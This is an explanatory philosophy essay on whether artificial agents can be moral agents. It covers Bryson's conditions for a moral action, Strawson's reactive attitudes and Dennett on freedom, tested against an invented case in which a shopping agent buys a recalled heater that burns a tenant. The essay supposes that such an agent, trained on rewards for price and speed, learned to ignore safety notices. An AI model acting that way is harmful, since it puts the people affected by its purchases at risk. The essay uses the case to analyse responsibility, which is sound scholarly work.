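# Morality as socially recognised choice, sanction and responsibility, and whether it can apply to artificial agents

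## Moral agency, responsibility and sanction

Moral agents are those who have to answer for what they do. Most adults are moral agents, newborn babies are not, and philosophers disagree about companies and, increasingly, about software. Much of the disagreement is about what makes something a moral agent. Some philosophers think it is abilities such as understanding and self-control. Others think it depends on whom a society holds to account. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson takes the second view in *Patiency is not a virtue* (2018). She considers a moral agent to be something that a society deems responsible for its actions, and argues that a society could make a machine a moral agent but shouldn't.

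In an invented case, Dana lets a flat to a student, and the heating fails in January. She tells a shopping agent to order a cheap electric heater and not to bother her with questions. The agent compares forty listings and buys the cheapest. The manufacturer had recalled that model in the autumn because of a fire risk, and a recall notice appears halfway down the product page. A week later the heater catches fire and burns the student's hand.

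Suppose the student wants to hold the software responsible. She could shout at it, or demand an explanation and probably get a fluent apology. She can't get compensation from it, because it owns nothing. Its developer could retrain or delete it, but removing a faulty boiler doesn't punish the boiler. Whether any of this amounts to holding the software responsible depends on what responsibility is.

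### Agents, patients and three kinds of responsibility

In the minimal sense common in computing, an agent is anything that selects and carries out actions towards a goal, so the shopping agent and a fox are both agents. A moral agent is also responsible for those actions. Bryson holds that an agent has this responsibility if a society deems it to, but many other writers reserve the term "moral agent" for beings with particular mental capacities.

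A moral patient, in Bryson's usage, is something whose well-being a society deems itself responsible for preserving. The student is both agent and patient, while a newborn is only a patient. In theory, something could also be an agent without being a patient. Gogoshin (2021), in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, reports that the philosopher Christian List sees no reason in principle why an AI system could not be morally responsible, but thinks that currently feasible systems lack consciousness and so fall outside the full protection that conscious beings enjoy.

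"Responsible" can refer to causal responsibility, moral responsibility or liability, and the heater case shows how they differ. The agent's purchase, Dana's instruction, the manufacturer's wiring and the cold weather all helped to cause the fire, but causal responsibility alone does not imply blame. Whoever is morally responsible must answer for the harm and may deserve blame or a penalty. Liability is a legal duty to compensate or to undergo punishment, and it can exist without moral fault. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021), in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, give strict and vicarious liability as examples. Under strict liability, a manufacturer may have to pay for a defective heater however careful it was, and under vicarious liability, an employer pays for what an employee did. A court could therefore order someone to compensate the student without finding that anyone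 had behaved badly. Similarly, a law that made the software liable would not show that it deserved blame.

Dana's own moral position is less clear. She didn't know about the recall, and ignorance often excuses. But philosophers allow that a person who fails the conditions for responsibility when she acts may still be responsible if she met them at some suitable earlier time. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* calls this "tracing". Dana met the conditions when she told the agent to buy the cheapest heater and ask nothing. If she could have foreseen that the agent might then pick something dangerous, she was at fault when she gave those instructions. If no one, including the developer, could have foreseen it, the case may be what philosophers call a responsibility gap, a harm caused by a machine for which, some argue, no human can fairly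 be held responsible.

Another question is whose job it was to check for recalls. Lima and colleagues distinguish eight notions of responsibility, several of which concern the future rather than the past. One of these is having a task, and another is having an obligation to ensure that something happens, whether or not one does it oneself. Dana gave the agent the task of choosing a heater, but she didn't necessarily give up the obligation to ensure that her tenant got a safe one. People who say that a machine "was responsible for" some work often mean only that it had the task, and then assume that it must answer for the result. Here, "responsibility" without an adjective means being the one who must answer for the result and may face blame or a penalty.

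"Sanction" is more confusing, because its two meanings are nearly opposite. It can mean approving something, as when a landlord sanctions a purchase, or punishing someone, as when a court sanctions a landlord. Writing on machine morality often uses both meanings, sometimes on the same page. From here on, "socially approved" describes an action that a society permits or favours, and "penalty" means a burden imposed for breaking a norm. Dana's society does not approve of giving tenants recalled heaters, and it may penalise people who do. Compensation is not always a penalty, since an insurer can pay the student's medical bill without having broken a norm.

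### Responsibility as a set of capacities

Capacity-based theories make responsibility depend on facts about the agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes judging someone responsible, as a first approximation, as crediting that person with certain powers and seeing the behaviour as an exercise of them. Most theorists accept at least two conditions for responsibility, according to the encyclopedia's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Responsibility*. The agent must have the right sort of control over the action, which force or coercion would remove, and must know certain things, including what it is doing and which moral reasons bear on the action.

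A popular account explains control as "reasons-responsiveness". A mechanism is reasons-responsive if it flexibly produces different responses when there are sufficient reasons for them. If the price of the heater rises by twenty euros, the shopping agent buys a different one, so it responds to prices. If the heater has a recall notice instead, the agent on this occasion still buys it. But an engineer could repeat the purchase a thousand times, and if the agent avoided the recalled heater in 990 runs, its failure would start to look like a lapse in a mechanism that usually works.

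People have lapses too, and philosophers have found it hard to explain why they are responsible for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a case from Samuel Murray and Manuel Vargas in which a man called Randy promises to pick up some bourbon on his way to work, starts thinking about a paper he is writing, and drives past the shop. He never decided to break his promise, but he still seems to owe an apology. One explanation is that the mechanism steering his attention normally tracks his aims and priorities, and that this gives him enough control to be responsible. This explanation might appeal to someone who wants to hold machines responsible, since it does not require the agent to have deliberated.

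Knowledge is a bigger obstacle for the software. The program may well have processed the words of the recall notice, but capacity theorists would dispute whether that amounts to knowing that a tenant could get hurt and that this is a reason against the purchase. Some would also require consciousness or empathy. Counting the program's successful purchases will not settle the dispute.

Facts about the mechanisms behind behaviour can cast doubt on judgments about human responsibility too. Evidence reviewed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that addicted people pass up drugs for modest rewards, or when a police officer is standing next to them. This counts against the view, held by many philosophers, that addicts lack control because their desires are irresistible. But addicted people also try to quit, succeed for days or weeks, and then relapse, which is hard to reconcile with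 full control. On a capacity-based theory, we can't judge how responsible they are until research settles how much control they have.

### Responsibility as a practice

The other family of theories begins with what people do when they hold one another responsible. Its classic source is *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), a lecture to the British Academy by the Oxford philosopher P. F. Strawson. De Mesel and Cuypers (2024) rank it among the most influential papers of twentieth-century analytic philosophy in *Strawson's Account of Morality and Its Implications for Central Themes*.

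Strawson was responding to an old dispute about determinism, which is roughly the thesis that earlier causes fix everything that happens, including human choices. (He said he did not know exactly what the thesis was.) Those he called pessimists thought that nobody deserves blame if determinism is true. The optimists replied that blame and punishment regulate behaviour in useful ways, and that this is enough to justify them whether or not determinism is true. Strawson thought both sides had overlooked something ordinary.

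Strawson asked his audience to consider how it feels to be hurt by someone else. If a man treads on my hand by accident while trying to help me, it may hurt as much as if he had done it out of contempt, but I will feel a certain kind of resentment only in the second case. I resent the attitude that the act displays. Strawson called such responses reactive attitudes. Mason (2013), in *Attitudes, Reactive*, summarises them as responses to the goodwill, ill will or indifference that people show towards each other and themselves. They include gratitude, forgiveness and hurt feelings. They rest on a demand that other people treat us with some degree of goodwill, or at least without malice or disregard.

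We make the same demand on behalf of others and on ourselves. In the heater case, the student may resent Dana, the student's brother may be indignant on the student's behalf, and Dana may feel guilty. Strawson thought that human beings have all three kinds of attitude or none. Someone who resented every slight to himself but felt nothing about slights to others would be a sort of moral solipsist, and Strawson doubted that such a person was more than a conceptual possibility.

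Much of the lecture is about when we set these attitudes aside, and Strawson distinguished two kinds of plea. Excuses such as "She didn't know" and "he was pushed" show that the injury did not express ill will, without changing the person's general standing. We still expect goodwill from Dana even if we accept that she knew nothing about the recall. Pleas that someone is only a child, is severely deluded or is acting under compulsion raise doubt about whether the ordinary demand for goodwill applies to that agent at all.

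Where it doesn't apply, we tend to adopt what Strawson called the objective attitude. We see the person as someone to manage, treat, train or perhaps avoid. We may still pity or fear him, or even love him in some ways, but we can't resent him or feel grateful to him. We can fight him but not quarrel with him. To that extent we no longer see him as a member of the moral community, Strawson's phrase for those subject to moral demands. We can also take this attitude towards an ordinary colleague for a while, out of curiosity or as relief from the strain of dealing with him, though Strawson thought that nobody could keep it up for long with everyone.

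Children only gradually become able to hold reactive attitudes and to be proper objects of them, so parents alternate between training a child and reproaching her. The reproaches are at first a kind of rehearsal. Punishing a child is only partly like punishing an adult.

"It's only a program" sounds like "he's only a child". If it works as the same kind of plea, the sensible response to the shopping agent is to repair it, restrict it or stop using it, and anger at it is misplaced. The parallel is imperfect, because parents scold a child partly because she will grow into someone who can take the scolding to heart, and we have no assurance that shopping software will develop in this way. Strawson also placed people who are wholly impervious to guilt, remorse and the like outside the moral community. A program that prints an apology because apologies please customers seems to belong with them.

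Gogoshin follows Strawson in starting from the practice of holding people responsible, but concludes that a robot could be responsible too. Gogoshin looks at what praise and blame actually track, and finds that it is the ability to behave reliably as society's norms require. A robot with that ability would be responsible, whatever went on inside it. List also allows for responsible machines, but fixes the conditions for responsibility in advance (moral agency, knowledge and control) and then asks whether a machine could meet them. Whether a theory starts from capacities or practices therefore doesn't settle whether it allows for responsible machines.

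Practice-based theories also take capacities into account, and they can accept that a child's immaturity is a fact about the child. But while capacity theorists think we are right to blame adults because adults have certain powers, Strawson thinks those powers matter because of the part they play in relationships built on mutual demands. His view does not imply that a widow is responsible for a failed harvest just because her village blames her, since the practice of blame contains its own standards. She did nothing to the harvest, and anyone who understands blame can see that this is a reason to withdraw it. Strawson did deny that the practice as a whole needs, or could have, a justification from outside.

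### Where Bryson's account comes in

Bryson trained in artificial intelligence and psychology and is Professor of Ethics and Technology at the Hertie School in Berlin. She published her account first in a symposium version in 2012, then in a 2016 paper for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), and then in a 2018 article in the journal *Ethics and Information Technology*.

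Bryson assumes that ethics is the set of behaviour that maintains a society. Because societies constantly rebuild both their tools and their ethical systems, people have to decide what standing to give a machine, and no discovery about its inner workings could settle whether it is a moral agent. She allows that a machine might one day perform a moral action, which she defines by three conditions on choice, social approval and recognition. But she opposes holding the machine responsible for that action, partly because the people who build, sell and use it could then escape responsibility.

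Bryson's account starts from what maintains a society, so it somewhat resembles the view of Strawson's optimist. Strawson agreed with the optimist that punishment and blame are useful, but he objected that describing them only as instruments of policy leaves out what we mean by desert and guilt, and in effect takes the objective attitude to everybody. How strongly this objection applies to Bryson depends partly on how one reads Strawson. McGeer (2014) reads him as a consequentialist, someone who judges practices by their results, and on that reading his view is fairly close to Bryson's.

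Strawson and Bryson differ more plainly over how much a society gets to choose. Strawson thought that the reactive attitudes come with human life and that no society could choose to give them up, though he left endless room for changes within the framework. Admitting a new kind of member seems to be such a change, and so something a society could decide, as Bryson says. But if people turn out to resent a talkative shopping agent as readily as a careless landlord, a decision to exclude such agents may be hard to carry out.

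## The three conditions for a moral action

Bryson's premise that ethics is whatever maintains a society covers many kinds of behaviour. Some, such as refraining from murder and theft, are found almost everywhere. Others are local customs that give a society its identity or help it support itself in a particular place. Bryson admits that this is a radical departure from convention. By her definition, every society that holds together has some sort of ethics, whereas most people think of ethics as a standard for judging societies.

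Holding a society together costs somebody something. Roads and armies benefit everyone, including people who contribute nothing, so why does anyone pay for them? Bryson starts from Hamilton's rule in evolutionary biology. Natural selection can favour an act that costs the doer c if

c < b₁r₁ + b₂r₂ + …

where each b is the benefit to one recipient and each r is that recipient's relatedness to the doer. Full siblings have a relatedness of about one half, so an act that costs one unit can pay off if it gives three siblings one unit each. Bryson suggests that humans also treat people who share their ideas as a kind of relative, which would help to explain why strangers fund the same army.

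If ethics is whatever maintains a society, it should change with the society's circumstances, and Bryson thinks it does. When human life was worth less relative to other resources, she writes, murder was more common and societies punished it less. People seldom see these as changes in their ethics. They describe the end of legal slavery, for example, as a correction to match what their principles had always meant. Bryson suspects that pretending ethics is permanent is useful, because people who kept reconsidering their basic rules would get little else done. She compares them to early computers that switched between two large programs so quickly that they spent most of their time loading.

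### What the yeast example supports

Bryson's main illustration is yeast. Yeast cells have no stomachs, so some strains digest sucrose (table sugar) by releasing an enzyme called invertase, which splits it into simpler sugars outside the cell. Neighbouring cells can eat those sugars too, and strains that make no invertase live partly on them. The producers therefore look like good citizens and the non-producers like free-riders.

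MacLean, Fuentes-Hernandez and colleagues (2010), in *A Mixture of “Cheats” and “Co-Operators” Can Enable Maximal Group Benefit*, tested whether the free-riders do any harm. Where there was no sucrose to digest, non-producers had a 4 percent fitness advantage because they did not make the enzyme. On sucrose, a population of producers reached 0.56 doublings an hour, while a population of non-producers reached only 0.46. Yet the final population was largest when a plate held both strains.

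The usual expectation comes from a simple game. Two drivers are stuck in a snowdrift. Getting home is worth 10 points to each, and clearing the snow takes away 4 points, split equally if both shovel. If both shovel, each ends up with 8. If only one does, the shoveller gets 6 and the idler gets 10, which still averages 8. If neither does, both get nothing. A population of shovellers does best because it never produces a pair of idlers. A mixed population could do better only if a shoveller and an idler together got more than two shovellers do.

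Yeast can meet that requirement because it uses sugar wastefully. When every cell makes the enzyme, simple sugar builds up fast and the cells burn it quickly and inefficiently. With a few non-producers, less sugar is released at once and the supply lasts longer, so the colony grows more on the same amount of sucrose. Producers also adjust their output to the simple sugar around them, not to the sucrose left to digest, so they keep making the enzyme after the sucrose has run out. MacLean and colleagues doubted that "co-operation" was the right word for making more enzyme when this left all the cells worse off.

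Bryson concludes that an apparently selfish act can serve the group, and that the best amount of public spirit varies. For example, a country may benefit from spending on its army when invasion threatens and on local business when it doesn't. She suggests that calling a contribution "good" and giving status to people who make it might be a quick way to get more of it. The yeast experiment makes this suggestion reasonable.

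But the experiment doesn't establish Bryson's further claim that the species as a whole achieves the greatest good through this mixture. Competition between the cells pushed the share of producers towards about 38 percent in well-mixed cultures and 46 percent in poorly mixed ones. In MacLean and colleagues' model, the share at which competition settles doesn't give the most growth. It gives more growth than having only producers, but what is best for a cell still conflicts with what is best for the group. The advantage of a mixture also disappeared when sucrose was very scarce, and when the researchers shook the flasks hard enough for all the cells to share equally. In the model, it also disappeared if enzyme production tracked the amount of sucrose, so a society that knew exactly how much public spirit it needed might not benefit from free-riders.

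It isn't clear that wild yeast lives like this. Bozdag and Greig (2014), in *The genetics of a putative social trait in natural populations of yeast*, tested 110 strains from natural habitats, mostly oak and maple trees, and found that all of them made the enzyme. An earlier survey had found eleven non-producers among 91 strains, but seven of the eleven came from olive processing or human faeces, where there is little sucrose to digest. Bozdag and Greig argue that yeast lost or gained the enzyme to suit the local food supply, and that cheating had little to do with it. Greig also co-authored the 2010 experiment.

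Even a perfect yeast example could show only how a mixture of behaviours can sustain a group, not that this is what human ethics is. Bryson herself says that a yeast cell has no choice, because its strain determines what it does, and that facts about where our ethics came from don't tell us where it should go. Taken literally, her definition would give yeast an ethics too, so she needs something else to distinguish a landlord's decision from the release of an enzyme.

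### Choice, social benefit and recognition

Bryson calls an action moral if it meets three conditions. The situation must allow the agent more than one possible action. A society must consider at least one of those actions more socially beneficial than the others. The agent must be able to recognise which action that is and act on that information.

Dana's shopping agent seems to meet the condition of choice easily, since it had forty heaters to choose from. A sceptic could reply that, given the same instructions, web pages and random numbers, the program would have bought the same heater every time, so only one purchase was possible. But if determinism is true, the same goes for Dana. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, on whom Bryson draws, has an answer that applies to both. His *Response to De Caro, Lavazza, Lemos, and Pereboom* (2017) describes two imaginary women, Ann and Barbara, who face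 the same decision, which Ann makes badly and Barbara makes well. He says their brains might run the same program, with the equivalent of a coin flip leading Ann to the worse choice. In that case there is nothing in Ann's brain to repair, and the better choice was as accessible to her as to Barbara. In this sense, a choice is possible for an agent if the agent has the competence to make it. Bryson doesn't say she means this, but her examples require nothing stronger.

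The condition of social benefit depends on what the society, rather than the agent, considers beneficial. When Dana chooses a heater for a tenant, choosing between white and grey is not a moral action because nobody cares about the colour, but choosing between a safe heater and a recalled one is. The society may be wrong about what is beneficial. In a town where everyone believes that bleeding cures fever, people approve of fetching leeches for a feverish patient even if the treatment kills the patient.

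The society doesn't have to be human. Bryson deliberately includes actions by other species that their own society, or ours, approves or condemns. Other primates punish group members who are too brutal towards a subordinate, fail to call out when they find food, or mate secretly. Capuchin monkeys treat possession as ownership, and when Bryson once broke this rule, the whole colony barked at her, including monkeys that hadn't seen what she did.

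Recognition causes most of the difficulty. Bryson allows that a pet can be good or bad if its owners have trained it to recognise a human rule and it has shown that it can choose between keeping the rule and breaking it. The case is stronger if the pet also behaves as though it expects a penalty for the wrong choice. A dog that eats a sausage off the table and slinks away before anyone comes in would qualify, even if it doesn't know why people object.

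The sausage theft also shows that a moral action, in Bryson's sense, can be bad. The agent must be able to act on what it recognises, but it doesn't have to. Her conditions determine which actions can be judged morally, which is why a dog, unlike a yeast cell, can misbehave.

This condition is weak enough for machines to meet. Bryson wrote in 2016 that there was "no question" that we could train or program machines to recognise which actions are more or less acceptable and to use that information in choosing. A current language-model agent can read a recall notice, explain why a landlord should avoid the heater, and buy a different one. A single lapse like the one with Dana's heater doesn't show that an agent lacks this ability. But if Dana's agent works in a way that would never have led it to consider recalls, buying the heater was not a moral action by the agent, though it may have been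 one by Dana.

### Freedom, and what Bryson takes from Dennett

Bryson holds that the essential property of a moral actor is freedom, by which she means "the socially-recognised capacity to exercise choice". She rejects language as an alternative because, if morality depended on language alone, increasingly talkative machines would be excellent candidates for moral actors.

The definition has two parts, and a person can meet one without the other. For example, a married woman may be able to weigh up a purchase as well as her husband can, but live in a society that gives him the final say over her money. She has the capacity to choose, but her society doesn't recognise it, so on Bryson's wording she lacks freedom in that respect.

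Bryson's source is Dennett's *Freedom Evolves* (2003), which argues that free will is real, compatible with determinism and a product of evolution. As Bryson reads him, human behaviour has become so complex that we have no better way to account for it than to hold the individual responsible. She concludes that if science later gives a better account of some behaviour, for instance by tracing it to insanity, then "fewer actions are moral". In 2018 she wrote more cautiously that fewer actions might be taken as moral. She also worried that if our inability to explain an agent is what makes it free, companies and institutions have a reason to make themselves and their software hard to understand.

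Dennett rejects the idea that better explanations of behaviour will eventually leave nobody responsible. In a passage from *Freedom Evolves*, quoted in the ScienceBlog post *Will neuroscience end responsibility?*, he denies that we are heading for a "medicalized" society where everyone is a victim of their background. He argues that people want others to hold them accountable because they so value being citizens in good standing, and that "Blame is the price we pay for credit." The philosopher Gregg Caruso, who later debated him, thinks that nobody is morally responsible. According to Why Evolution Is True's *Short take on a book* (2021), Caruso would treat offenders on a public-health model, quarantining them to protect others and, where possible, to cure them.

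Whether explanation threatens freedom depends on what freedom is. By 2017 Dennett was describing the kind of free will worth wanting as moral competence and membership in a fair society. Society invites us to take responsibility for our choices, and it would be unfair to ask this of the very young or the senile, who can't take part competently. Explaining a competence doesn't remove it, just as a physiologist who works out how a sprinter runs so fast doesn't slow her down. Some explanations do excuse people, because they show that a competence was missing.

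Bryson's claim about shrinking morality therefore rests on her reading of Dennett, and her definition of a moral action doesn't depend on it. None of the three conditions requires the behaviour to be unexplained. An engineer could trace every step by which a shopping agent rejected the recalled heater, and the purchase would still qualify as a moral action.

Bryson also disagrees with Dennett about animals. Malik (2013), in *on freedom and free will*, quotes him saying that human freedom is "found in only one species, us". In a review partly reproduced in book excerptise's *Freedom Evolves*, the philosopher John Gray objected that the belief in a special human freedom comes from religion, above all Christianity, and that Dennett was trying to rebuild it on scientific foundations. This objection does not apply to Bryson's version, which includes dogs and monkeys.

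### How the wording changed between 2016 and 2018

The recognition condition changed most. In 2016 Bryson required the agent to recognise which action is "socially sanctioned", meaning approved. The 2018 version required the agent to recognise which action is socially beneficial, "or at least socially sanctioned".

The 2016 wording of the recognition condition didn't quite fit the condition of social benefit, because a society can consider one action more beneficial and still approve of another. For example, a town might agree that reporting a dangerous employer benefits everyone, yet despise informers. Under the 2016 wording, a worker there met the recognition condition if she knew what her neighbours would approve of, even if she had no idea what would benefit them. The 2018 wording puts knowledge of benefit first but accepts knowledge of approval as a substitute. Without that substitute,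 dogs would fail the condition, because a dog can learn what its owner allows but presumably has no view on what benefits society. Most small children would be doubtful cases too.

The new wording also creates an ambiguity. The social benefit condition concerns what a society considers beneficial, but the 2018 recognition condition refers only to what is "socially beneficial". On a strict reading, an agent could satisfy it by recognising a real benefit that its society has overlooked. Bryson doesn't say whether she intended this.

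A smaller change removed a double use of "sanction". In 2016 Bryson wrote of "socially sanctioned" actions and, a few sentences later, of primates that "sanction" rule-breakers. In 2018 Bryson wrote instead that the primates "punish" them.

### Who acts and who answers

In 2016, Bryson went straight from noting that machines can recognise acceptable actions to asking whether we should build machines that would choose worse ones. Her most important addition in 2018 was that whoever takes a moral action is not necessarily the moral agent. We can certainly build AI to take moral actions, she says, but responsibility for them may lie partly or wholly with somebody else. Children, pets and robots may all know that they could have done better, but it is still up to the moral community to decide who is responsible for what they did.

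Bryson's case against holding machines responsible depends on separating moral action from responsibility. She accepts that machines can meet the three conditions for a moral action. If meeting them were enough for responsibility, she would have to accept that machines can be responsible, or keep making the conditions stricter as machines improved. Because she separates the two, people can still choose whether to hold machines responsible, however capable the machines become. She then approaches that choice by asking what would happen to a society that blamed its products.

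The table applies the 2018 wording to five cases. Bryson herself discusses pets, children and machines in general terms.

| | More than one action open? | Does society rank the actions? | Can it recognise the better one and act on it? | Who is deemed responsible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat in a rented flat | Barely: it can switch the heating on or off, but the temperature settles which | Yes, in January | No: it detects temperature, not what anyone approves of | Landlord, installer or manufacturer |
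| Trained dog near a sausage | Yes | Yes, in the household | Yes, as a matter of what is allowed | Owner, though the household may scold the dog |
| Seven-year-old who hits her brother | Yes | Yes | Yes, and she may partly see why | Parents for most legal purposes; often the child too at home |
| Adult who lets a flat | Yes | Yes | Yes | The adult |
| Language-model agent buying a heater | Yes | Yes | Often, though not reliably | The people who make, sell or use it |

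Meeting the three conditions in the first three columns doesn't determine who is held responsible, which is shown in the last. The dog, the child and the shopping agent all meet the conditions at least some of the time, but somebody else is usually held responsible for what they do. Families differ in how much they blame a child or a pet, and Bryson expects societies to differ in the same way over machines.

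She does see a difference between children and machines. A growing child demands more say, which becomes harder to refuse and safer to grant. Manufacturers mostly sell AI systems in their final form, as spell checkers or cars. This difference is less clear for software that its makers keep updating, but the makers still decide on each update.

However, if the conditions don't determine who is responsible, they can't explain why the adult in the table is responsible for her own actions and the shopping agent isn't. Capacity theorists would point to what the adult understands. Bryson can't rely on that, so she has to show that society does better by assigning responsibility the way it does.

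### Relativism, reformers and circularity

If ethics is whatever maintains a society, then a vicious society has an ethics too. Bryson accepts this even for the Nazis. She wrote in 2018 that they were not unethical, because they had an elaborate system of ethics. That system briefly helped them expand their power, but it also led to the deaths of a great many people, including Germans, and to its own destruction.

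Bryson thinks we can still compare societies, as long as we say what we are measuring. Abolishing slavery makes a society more egalitarian, and perhaps its laws more coherent, even if it doesn't make the society "more ethical" in some general sense. The difficulty is choosing the measure. The Nazis do badly if we measure survival, but a slave-owning empire that lasted for centuries does well. Both do badly if we measure equality, but her definition of ethics gives no reason to care about equality. She accepts this, and says that any recommendation depends on the kind of society one hopes to achieve. Her own aims are a coherent moral system and, where possible, little disruption to existing norms. These are sensible aims for fitting a new technology into a tolerable society, but in a slave society the wish to avoid disruption would have favoured the slave-owners.

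A further problem is that Bryson includes in ethics the behaviours that define a society's boundaries. A society that expels a minority may therefore be practising its ethics, and the people it expels no longer have a say in what counts as socially beneficial.

This objection is weaker against the three conditions than against the definition of ethics. An official who signs a deportation order, knowing what his government wants and able to refuse, has performed a moral action. "Moral" here means only that the action is open to moral judgment, so a critic can still judge it by a standard that his society rejected.

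Moral reformers are a related difficulty for Bryson's account. Suppose a woman hides a runaway slave in a town where nearly everyone thinks she ought to hand him over. She has a choice, the town ranks her options, and she knows how it ranks them. Her action therefore counts as a moral action in Bryson's sense, but a wrong one. If the town later changes its mind, people will say that she was right all along. Bryson's account explains why they will say this, since societies like to describe changes as corrections, but it still implies that she was wrong when she acted.

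Bryson has some possible replies. People belong to several societies at once, and she notes that families and clubs can add rules of their own. The woman may belong to a congregation that thinks society needs people to hide fugitives, in which case she is following one group's ranking against another's. The 2018 wording may also help, if recognising a benefit that the town has missed is enough. Bryson might also use the yeast example to argue that a group can gain from members who don't do what it calls good. But a reformer with no group behind her remains a problem. To say that she was right, we need a measure that her society doesn't supply, such as equality, and this again raises the question of where that measure comes from.

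The charge of circularity concerns the definition of a moral agent as something that a society deems responsible. On Bryson's account, a society defines itself and its moral agents by consensus. If this means the consensus of the moral agents, we must already know who they are in order to identify them.

One reply is that many social facts work like this. A banknote is money because people treat it as money, and we can describe that treatment without using the word "money" by saying that people give bread in exchange for the note. We can likewise describe people demanding explanations from someone, or fining him, without first settling whether he is a moral agent. Bryson also has an evolutionary answer. On her account, animals lived socially long before anyone had a concept of responsibility, and the capuchins barked at her without first having to recognise one another as moral agents. McElvery's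 *Dennett on Free Will and Moral Responsibility* describes a lecture in which Dennett talked about belonging to society's "Moral Agent Club". A club can admit new members even if nobody admitted its first member.

These replies remove the logical circle, but it is still hard to see how a society could be mistaken. Suppose a village blames its river for a flood and has it whipped. By Bryson's definition, the river is a moral agent in that village, although it meets none of the conditions of choice and recognition. Bryson can still criticise the villagers, because she wants a moral system to be coherent and accepts the principle that "ought" implies "can". A river can't follow rules, so a rule that binds it is as useless as an unenforceable law. This is a good objection, but it depends on what the river can do. An agent's abilities therefore still limit whom a society can sensibly hold responsible,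 even on an account that leaves the decision to the society.

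## The argument that blaming machines lets people evade responsibility

Suppose Dana tells her injured tenant that the shopping agent was to blame. The excuse would suit everyone involved except the tenant. Dana avoids a quarrel, the developer avoids a claim, and the shop that listed a recalled heater may never hear about it. Bryson fears that such excuses would become normal if societies made machines responsible. Her main concern is that people who market or operate AI could avoid responsibility unnecessarily. For example, a salesman might persuade customers to spend on a robot what their children or parents need, or citizens might blame a robot for needless deaths in a war that a politician chose to fight.

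Bryson does not number her steps, but the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Societies choose their norms and also build their artefacts. People decide what moral standing to give a machine, and they decide what kind of machine it will be.
2. A new norm should be coherent and, where possible, should disturb existing norms little.
3. The makers of a machine control whether it exists and how they build it.
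4. Under existing norms, people answer for what they control, and also for losing control of it.
5. To make a machine responsible for what its makers designed it to do would therefore disavow a responsibility that the makers already have.
6. So a society should not make machines responsible, and nobody should build a machine that we would have to treat that way.

The first premise is why Bryson thinks machines differ from animals and children. A society that worries about the suffering of horses can only change how it treats them. If it worries that robots might suffer when switched off, it can ban switching them off or build robots that wouldn't suffer from it. Bryson complains that even writers who saw that people construct moral standing overlooked the second option.

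The second premise restates Bryson's two aims for a moral system. Her preference for small changes follows common law, in which judges build on earlier decisions. This premise supports her conclusion only while existing norms blame people. If insurers, courts and customers had blamed software for thirty years, the wish to avoid disruption would be a reason to keep blaming it.

The argument depends mostly on its fourth premise. Bryson points out that if our dog or our car kills a child, nobody calls us murderers, but we can and should answer for negligence and manslaughter. She asks why a robot should be any different. The comparison is good, and it also shows that responsibility comes in degrees, since a man whose dog slips its lead has done something less bad than a man who sets the dog on a child.

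### A machine that acts of its own volition

Bryson accepts that machines can recognise which actions a society prefers, and asks whether it would be moral to build one that could choose the worse action of its own volition. Either answer leads back to the makers, who are responsible if the machine does what they designed it to do. On the account of freedom that Bryson takes from Dennett, saying that a machine acts of its own volition means that we can't predict it and have to resort to penalising it until it behaves. But a machine is only like that if somebody has made its workings obscure, and that person is to blame for the obscurity.

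There seems to be a third possibility. Dana's agent may have practised on thousands of shopping tasks that rewarded low prices and speed, and picked up the habit of not reading to the bottom of the page. This could have happened without anyone at the company that makes the agent telling it to ignore recall notices or hiding anything.

Bryson anticipates this, and does not count training a neural network as obscuring how a machine decides, even if nobody knows what the individual parts of the network represent. She says the basic principles of optimisation are well understood and "sufficient for moral clarity". Similarly, she says designers have to watch for and account for unexpected effects that emerge in complex systems. She adds that courts agree, though she cites no case.

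This answer is convincing for the heater. An agent that scores points only for price and speed will tend to sacrifice everything else, and a competent engineer should know that before the agent buys anything. But suppose the developer did score the agent on safety and tested it on hundreds of recalled products, and it failed only when the recall notice was a photograph of a printed page. The developer could not have predicted that from the principles of optimisation. This failure nearly meets Bryson's own test for volition, since nobody could have predicted it in practice. To hold the developer responsible, Bryson has to say that it was wrong to sell something so hard to predict. That may be true, but it doesn't follow from the unpredictability alone, because sometimes the only method that works is opaque.

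Bryson's third premise has a similar weakness. She writes that we have "perfect control over when and how a robot is created". This is fairly plausible as a claim about creation, since no company has to release a product, but companies do not have perfect control over everything the product then does. Porter, Ryan and colleagues explain in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) that machine learning lets a system reach a goal without explicit instructions, so its makers are less certain of its outputs than the makers of ordinary software are of theirs.

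Bryson's argument doesn't require perfect control, as her dog example shows. Owners are responsible for a bite they didn't choose or foresee because they kept the dog and were supposed to restrain it.

### Support from Johnson, the EPSRC and the philosophy of autonomy

The philosopher Deborah Johnson gave a more direct answer to the problem of unforeseen behaviour before Bryson's 2016 paper. Her *Computer systems* (2006) begins with five conditions that philosophers usually set for an action. The agent must have mental states, including an intending to act. It must do something outwardly, its mental states must cause what it does, the behaviour must have an effect, and the effect must fall on someone it can help or harm. Johnson thinks computers can plausibly meet all of these except the first. A program's internal states cause its output, and that output can turn off a life-support machine,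 but the program has no intending to act.

To show what computers lack, Johnson imagines two men, John and Jack, who have the same beliefs and desires about a woman called Mary. Both have a gun within reach, but only John shoots her. Johnson says that John had formed an intending to act, which came from his freedom. She admits that human freedom, which she takes to be non-deterministic, is somewhat mysterious, and says we can't know whether a non-deterministic computer would be free in the same way. Yet she concludes that computers can never be moral agents, which is too strong a claim if we can't know whether they could be free. Bryson thinks that freedom is compatible with determinism and that society decides the status of machines, so her argument doesn't need this part of Johnson's.

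Philosophers had tended to group machines with rocks and rivers, as mechanisms outside morality. Johnson says that artefacts have intentionality in a limited sense, because their designers have set them up to respond to certain inputs in certain ways. If a child steps on a landmine years after soldiers buried it, neither the soldiers nor the designer intended to kill that child, but their intentions still explain why the mine was there and why it exploded under pressure. Johnson wants moral evaluation to cover the designer, the artefact and the user together.

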